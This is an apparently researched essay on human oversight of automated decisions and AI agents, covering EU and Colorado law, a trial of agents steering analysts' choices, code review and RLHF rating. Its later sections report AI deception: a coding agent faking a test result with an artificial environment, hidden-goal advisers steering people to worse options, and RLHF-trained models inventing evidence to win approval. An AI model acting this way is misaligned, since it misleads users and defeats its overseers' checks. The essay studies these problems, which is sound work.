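The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 also deals directly with cases like the Uber drivers'. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a precise, substantiated answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation.

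These rights apply whether or not a decision was "solely" automated, so a driver no longer has to prove that the review was a sham to get an explanation. This removes an odd result of Article 22, under which a slightly better reviewer leaves the driver with fewer rights.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these reviewers for overriding the systems. This protection could matter as much as formal authority. UnitedHealth's staff, for example, may have had formal authority to depart from nH Predict's estimates, but not their managers' support.

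A platform could still have someone in Kraków click "confirm" on every flag and call this a human decision. The written reasons would make that riskier, because a driver could point out that they leave out the closed bridge.

EU states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will take time to establish which of them have done so fully. A directive generally can't create obligations for a private company until a state has passed a law, so a driver in a state that missed the deadline can't simply sue Uber under it. The driver can still ask national courts to interpret existing law in line with the directive. The GDPR, by contrast, applies directly in every EU state without needing a national law.

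### Colorado's presumption

In Amsterdam, the drivers had to go to court before anyone asked Uber for evidence of its reviews. Under Colorado's new law, companies should have this evidence ready. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people certain rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them, for example in hiring, lending or housing. To meet that standard, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

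The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The main provision, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), covers scores, ranks, classifications and recommendations that a tool produces about a person. If the employer reviews such an output before or during a decision, the output is presumed to have materially influenced that decision unless the employer rebuts this with evidence.

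In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the work sample review and interviews. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the presumption stands.

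The left column of this table lists the kinds of evidence that, according to Staney, the adopted rules name. The right column lists records an employer could use.

| Evidence that counts | Records that might show it |
|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial other information | Dated interview notes and marks for work samples |
| Enough time for that review | The number of candidates per manager and the time spent on each |
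| Authority to conduct an independent review | A written policy, and past cases in which managers departed from the score |
| Expertise in the subject | The manager's experience in the kind of work the job involves |
| A decision that differed from the output | The score next to the final decision |

Records like these work better for candidates the manager met. Suppose 200 people apply, software ranks them, and the manager interviews the top ten. The interview notes could rebut the presumption for those ten but not for the other 190, whose applications nobody opened. Reading those at five minutes each would take almost 16 hours. To save this time, an employer could accept that the law covers the tool and give the rejected candidates their rights.

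### Agreement with the score

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an October draft of the rules, which presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, which Crenshaw said would penalise accuracy and give employers less reason to use human review.

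Agreement between a manager and a tool is by itself weak evidence that the tool influenced the manager. If each makes the correct yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of candidates even if the manager never sees the tool's score.

But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer can do that much more easily than a rejected candidate. An employer that keeps good records also has a reason to carry out real reviews, since the law may then not apply to its tool. The objection is stronger for small employers, who may review candidates carefully but keep few records.

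Records of a careful review don't prove that the review was independent. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for when an output counts as trivial. Under the stricter one, an output was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the looser one, an output could count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw welcomed the department's choice of the looser standard.

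Suppose a manager sees that a candidate scored 35 out of 100 and then interviews them. The low score could make the manager ask harder questions and take a hesitant answer as a bad sign. The notes would show a thorough interview that supports rejection, but nobody could tell from them what the manager would have thought without the score. A judgement recorded before the manager saw the score would show this. Employers can still record one, and it would be good evidence of independent review, but the looser standard gives them less reason to.

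### What a rejected candidate gets

If the law covers the tool, the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewers, for instance by stating that the employer weighted the tool's score the same as its interviewers' scores.

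The candidate can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines this review more strictly than most laws do. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and know the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 45 days to finish the review and prohibit the use of AI to assist with it.

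This law might do little to help Uber drivers. It covers work only if that work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes some activities related to fraud prevention. Colorado has a separate law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, according to National Law Review.

Candidates also can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Companies have 60 days to fix a violation. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026. According to Staney, a court order blocks enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

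### Do these rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and often follow it when it is wrong or override it when it is right.

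If so, a requirement for human oversight gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that would be unacceptable on its own by promising that a person will check its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer, who may have had little chance of catching the mistake.

Green would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

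Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules do more than catch errors. A named person who must give reasons can be questioned and held responsible, and someone who has lost their job or a loan can appeal. These benefits don't require reviewers to be more accurate than the software. Appeals also bring in information that neither the software nor the original reviewer had, such as the driver's account of the trip.

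The Uber case supports both sides. Uber cited its human reviewers as a defence and the lower court accepted that defence, which is what Green warns about. But the drivers got an explanation only because the law let a court examine the human involvement. Without Article 22, Uber could have admitted that nobody checked the flags, and the drivers would have had a weaker claim to know how the system worked.

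I think Green is right about review before a decision takes effect, where the reviewer often has no more information than the software and nobody objects if they approve everything. The reply is stronger for appeals, as long as people know enough to make one. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's draft rules, that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill also proposes that companies keep records of what their reviewers considered.

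Appeals can't replace the evidence Green demands, though, because many people never appeal. A regulator could require a company like Uber to test its risk team with a sample of flags already known to be false and report how many the team rejected. Neither Article 22 nor Colorado's law expressly requires such a test, but it would have answered the question before the Amsterdam court much more directly than a description of the team's procedures.

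## Analysts and programmers reviewing the work of AI agents

A regulator could test Uber's risk team with false flags because somebody would know the right answers. Many of the choices that AI agents now make have no single right answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. (In this section, "agent" means software and not a call-centre employee.)

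An agent analysing a dataset may make dozens of choices, such as which records to drop and which statistical method to use, but the reviewer sees the finished report and the agent's own account of how it got there. By contrast, a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at the same image. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that a person who hands over an analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible. Even a reviewer who knows all this might not realise that another, equally good method would have given a different answer.

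Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a randomised trial to test this assumption.

### A coin flip for each choice

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial in which 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what, evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised advice for any farm that wanted it, and the analysts had to recommend either offering the programme to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Farms had chosen whether to join, so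 the analysts couldn't simply compare those that joined with those that didn't.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
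| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All the cooperative's members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know any of this.

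Choices like these can reverse a recommendation. Suppose one large farm grows half the cooperative's crop and nine small farms grow the rest, and the advice raises output by 8% on the large farm and 1% on each small one. The average gain is 4.5% if the analyst weights farms by production, which meets the board's target, but only 1.7% if every farm counts equally. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the increase in the cooperative's total production and the second measures the average percentage gain per farm.

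### How often the analysts followed the agent

On the first four decisions, a coin flip determined the agent's option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have chosen it 50% of the time.

Some of the 86% therefore matched by chance. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices, or 14% of all decisions, matched the agent's preference.

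Many analysts had probably not formed a view before seeing the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences between these groups.

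The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted that choice by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With so few participants, the result is compatible with no effect or with one about twice as large. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. This effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

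The agent could affect the outcome without swaying the last decision, because the earlier choices helped determine whether the estimated gain met the board's target. The four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the planned tests, but the result is plausible. An analyst could think hard about whether to roll out the programme and still rely on an estimate that the agent had largely determined.

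### Deference without a mistake

The 86% measures deference, meaning how often people let the agent decide. None of this is over-reliance as the term is used for doctors and radiologists, because that requires the AI's advice to be wrong. Here both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent every time made no error.

*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants had four options to choose from, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The researchers gave some AI advisers a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, such as a product that locked them into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of participants preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times.

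The analysts may not have done anything wrong. People should change their minds when a colleague makes a good argument, especially when they have no firm view. If two methods are equally sound, an analyst who contests every sensible suggestion will finish later with no better result. Herdağdelen and colleagues also can't tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

However, the agent seldom explained to the analysts why a competent person might choose the other option. If it had argued for that option instead, most of them would have accepted that argument. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of which option was better. An organisation that pays an expert to approve an analysis presumably expects the approval to depend on more than which argument the expert heard first.

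The choice between defensible options also matters. Whether to weight farms by production or equally depends partly on whether the programme is meant to increase total output or help the typical member. The board should make that choice, but it can't if the analyst doesn't notice that there is a choice to make.

The trial assigned the agent's preferences at random. Outside the trial nobody does this, which may make matters worse. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams independently choose between two equally good methods, the chance that all ten pick the same one is only 1 in 512. If all ten use an agent with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance that they all pick the agent's method is 22%. Readers might take this agreement as strong confirmation when it mostly reflects the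 teams' choice of software. Anthropic researchers who surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 raised a similar concern about AI's "distinctive analytical choices" shaping what we believe about society.

An agent's habits can also have little to do with the question it is answering. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an agent repeat analyses that its own staff had done. In one, the agent reported effects on individuals whenever it worked in the programming language R and effects on the whole population whenever it worked in Python, apparently because different software libraries are popular in each language. In another, a difference-in-differences analysis, the agent's modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent missed this in every run, an error that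 someone who read only its report could easily have overlooked.

### Explanations that leave out the agent

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

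When people have to justify a method, they normally give reasons for it, not the name of whoever suggested it. An analyst who found an argument convincing could honestly repeat it as their own, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the other analysts were hiding something.

But a manager who read these explanations could not have told independent judgement from deference. This is a problem for rules like Colorado's, under which notes of a careful review can help an employer show that a score didn't decide the outcome. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

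People were bad at reporting what influenced their judgement long before AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. Both groups' valuations followed those prices equally closely. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their own judgement.

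### Analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Six of their 11 analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in flaws. But the analysts chose whether to work with AI, so those who worked without it may have been less skilled or less motivated. Some may also have been out of practice at coding unaided, much as doctors may lose skill after relying on AI. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning analysts to work with or without the agent.

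If the true benefit is anywhere near this size, it probably outweighs the harm from deference, because a serious coding error can make an analysis plainly wrong, while the agent's preferred weighting still gives one of two reasonable answers. The trial therefore gives little reason to ban agents from such work, but good reason to make them present both options.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan before collecting data stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which almost any reasonable analysis would find. It matters more for the final recommendation, where a slightly different test might have changed whether the result was statistically significant.

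The trial probably also overstates how much an ordinary agent sways people. The researchers had told this agent to take a side, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. Someone who has evaluated farm programmes for a decade would probably already have firm views on how to measure productivity.

Expertise did seem to help in a different study. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent to work on a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output.

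The two findings are compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid solution because it contains an error. In Anthropic's trial, both options were sound, so an expert would have had no error to notice. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will approve whichever option the agent chooses.

### Approval prompts

Many agents allow more direct human review by asking for permission before they act. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. If the user instead lets the agent approve all its own actions, it carries on unless the user interrupts, and the user becomes a switch.

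Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions with an agent used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The data cover people who had signed up within the previous five months, so those who reached 750 sessions were unusually keen users who averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. It may be, but people who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, while 17% were because the agent was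 slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns. We don't know how many turns needed correcting, so we can't tell whether that is a lot.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. A user who approves 99% of requests may not be reading them, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. Planting harmless errors would help to show which explanation is correct, as with call-centre scores.

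If an agent asks for approval 200 times during a long task and each request takes ten seconds to read, the user spends about 33 minutes reading them. If one request in 200 is dangerous, the user has to stay alert through an average of 199 safe ones to catch it. Most people would probably start clicking faster or turn the prompts off.

This may be why people are less involved in harder work. Among other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. (Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person checked the work later.)

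Even a user who reads every approval prompt may never get to make the important decisions. These prompts are good for catching actions that could do damage, such as deleting a database, but none of the four analytical choices in the farm trial was dangerous in that way. A command to calculate yield per hectare is as safe as one to calculate yield per unit of cost, so an analyst could correctly approve every command without considering which measure to use.

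Agents can also stop to ask the user which approach to take. When Claude Code stopped on its own, this was the most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, while only 11% were to get approval for an action. It also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are probably more useful to an analyst than permission requests, as long as the agent doesn't recommend an option before the analyst has thought about it.

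### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Programmers at software companies reviewed each other's work long before AI. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments and decides whether to accept it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) says that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding why a change was made and how it is supposed to behave.

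A reviewer can ask a programmer why they chose one design over another, but if an agent wrote the code, the colleague who submitted it may not know. The reviewer can ask the agent, but its answer may be no more balanced than the explanations the farm analysts heard.

Programmers also have more to review. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls review the next bottleneck, and Kamalı and colleagues cite research showing that AI-generated changes need more rounds of review than human ones. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it, so review takes a fifth of their combined time. If AI halves the writing time, the programmer produces two changes in the same four hours, which take two hours to review. If each change also needs a second round as long as the first, review takes four hours, or half of their combined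 time. A team that doesn't set aside this time will have to review less carefully or let changes pile up.

AI can also help with the reviewing, but the evidence so far is modest. In research that Kamalı and colleagues cite, reviewers with AI assistance found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The extra comments might distract reviewers from serious problems.

In 1976 Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections, in which a small team with assigned roles prepared separately, met to go through a program and then checked every correction. Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases. Most companies later switched to quicker reviews by one or two colleagues. They could hardly inspect everything an agent writes this way, but they could inspect code that handles payments or patient data.

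Unlike the analysts in the farm trial, programmers can often run the code to see whether it works. This is much better evidence than an explanation, as long as the agent doesn't control the test. In danluu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a programmer recalls asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said that a test confirmed it. When asked for proof, it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. The programmer then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

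This is one anecdote about a model that is now old, and the agent's next answer was correct. The programmer thought the agent had still saved a lot of time. But the story shows why reviewers should run at least some of the tests themselves, especially when the evidence comes from the agent that did the work.

Programmers at Google DeepMind evidently still do a lot besides reading and approving finished code. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes programmers catch, or whether anyone reviewed the other 12% before it went into use.

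### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that the design of AI agents weakens human oversight. If they are right, telling reviewers to pay more attention won't help much, because the design makes oversight difficult even for conscientious reviewers.

There is a commercial reason to expect this. People buy agents to save themselves work, and every pause for a human decision reduces the saving. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stretch was still only about 45 seconds, so this applies mainly to the most ambitious tasks. In the farm trial, the agent usually spoke first and argued for one side, but a developer could change both features.

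People are still heavily involved in the work of AI agents, which is the best evidence against the argument. Besides the figure from Google DeepMind, Anthropic found that 73% of the actions by agents built on its models appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. But these figures measure whether a person took part, not whether the person affected the result. The farm analysts would have counted as steering the agent, because they gave it instructions throughout and submitted the recommendation themselves. Yet a coin flip settled most of their analytical choices.

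Users share some of the responsibility. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and people turn that off themselves. The analysts could have asked the agent for the case against its preferred option, and often didn't. Developers decide how easy it is to turn off the prompts, though they could say they are giving customers what they want.

The farm trial can't show how much an agent's design matters, because it varied which option the agent favoured but not how the agent presented it. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the analyst's view first. A follow-up trial could randomly assign analysts to agents that do one or the other. The extra time needed might be small. If analysts spent two minutes on each of the five decisions before seeing the agent's view, they would use ten of the 25 minutes that the agent appeared to save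 them.

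## Human raters checking AI outputs in model training

People who judge a model's outputs during training affect how it later answers everyone who uses it, while an analyst who approves an agent's work affects one report. AI companies pay contractors to do this training work and call them raters, annotators or AI trainers. Some raters compare answers written by a model. Others check labels that an AI system suggests for images, tables or text, and the corrected labels help train further models.

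### How ratings train a model

Companies commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see two or more answers to the same question and say which is better.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model can then score any answer.
3. The company adjusts the main model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

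McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF takes advantage of the fact that people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than write an ideal one. In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters, because paying people to score every answer would cost too much. One mistaken judgement can therefore affect the scores of many answers that nobody reads.

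In a common version of the method, the gap between two answers' scores determines how likely the reward model thinks raters are to prefer one of them:

probability that raters prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

Suppose answer A is right, while answer B is wrong but sounds more confident. If raters judge correctly in 60% of comparisons and guess in the other 40%, A wins 80% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 1.4 points higher than B. The gap would be larger without the guessing, but training still favours the right answer.

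Now suppose most raters don't know enough to spot B's mistake, and 70% of them prefer it because it sounds confident. B then scores about 0.85 points higher than A, and training makes confident wrong answers more common. Mistakes that raters share do more harm than random ones, because hiring more raters with the same gap in their knowledge would only add evidence for the wrong preference.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including RLHF. Developers don't always need raters for this stage. For instance, they can reward a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests, but many tasks have no such test.

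### Correcting an AI's suggestions

If a rater leaves a wrong label in place, the next model learns from it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people mentioned earlier, tested what makes raters correct such errors. On each screen, online workers in the United States saw a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

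Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

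People who had to enter the correct value marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference was not significant in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object, without making them less accurate overall on this mix of right and wrong suggestions.

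Whether that is a problem depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the extra work raises the share of errors that raters miss by three percentage points and lowers the share of correct suggestions they reject by nine points, which would roughly fit the accuracy figures. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, raters would miss one or two more errors but make about 85 fewer needless corrections. A company might be happy with that unless a missed error does far more damage than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues suggest that companies that want more corrections could have one group judge the suggestions and a second group correct those the first rejects.

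Accuracy also varied with attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more right ones. This held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

But the experiment gave sceptics an advantage, because four of the seven suggestions they were scored on were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have earned a score of 57%, and accepting them all would have earned 43%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of their better results.

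The type of error made a very large difference, but neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One suggestion was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Recognising that it was correct required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

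Shared mistakes like these do the most harm in training. If 69% of raters accept the same wrong value, a majority vote will usually confirm it. Raters who understand the subject would probably help more than a simpler form or a bonus. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without seeing an AI's supposed answer.

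### Training a model to win approval

A model trained on human approval may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs before and after training.

In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

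For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

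| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

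The outputs hardly became more correct, but people approved them more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result.

The trained model was better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing statistics and quotations, and its arguments no longer started in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Its faulty programs tended to be harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

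The time limit also made the stories hard to check. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words. At a normal reading speed, a person reads about 720 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of an average story.

### A flaw in the experiment

The results for the stories now look much less general than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that, in about 87% of cases, the main model couldn't have worked out the right answer from the remaining text. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, so the main model could learn little except how to sound plausible.

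Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. This time they gave both models the whole story and used a newer main model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole story accounted for most of the gain.

They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not ask people to judge the outputs, so their results don't show whether the model's remaining mistakes became more convincing, which can happen even as a model becomes more accurate. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly the original experiment shows that incentive's effect in ordinary training.

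Wen replied that the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. This is a reasonable point about raters who can't check an answer, but those judges had other help that the reward model lacked. The experiment is best seen as evidence of what happens when a reward depends almost entirely on how convincing an answer sounds. Training could come close to this when raters can't check the answers, but it doesn't have to when they can.

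The programming result is somewhat more reliable, because a program had to pass at least two tests to earn a reward. But the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

### AI critics for raters

If raters can't find the mistakes in an answer, another AI system might point them out. OpenAI tried this with summaries in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), and found that people noticed flaws much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In 2024 it applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT.

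To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written programs and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. They could easily tell whether a critique had found the bug because they had inserted it. CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, with a reward model learning from the contractors' rankings and CriticGPT learning to write critiques that scored well.

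Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience took about 50 minutes to write each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person using CriticGPT to those by a person working alone 60% of the time.

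The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques gave such low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some second raters may also have believed in problems that didn't exist.

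CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. In one published example, it made two specific criticisms of a short encryption program, at least one of which the researchers say was invented. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best ratings. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that its trainers sometimes gave wrong ratings after seeing invented problems.

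People who worked with CriticGPT removed some of the nonexistent bugs it reported, so their critiques contained fewer of these than the critiques it wrote alone. But they didn't make the critiques more thorough, and they deleted comments more often than they added them. Like reviewers of flagged cases, they were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding what the software had missed.

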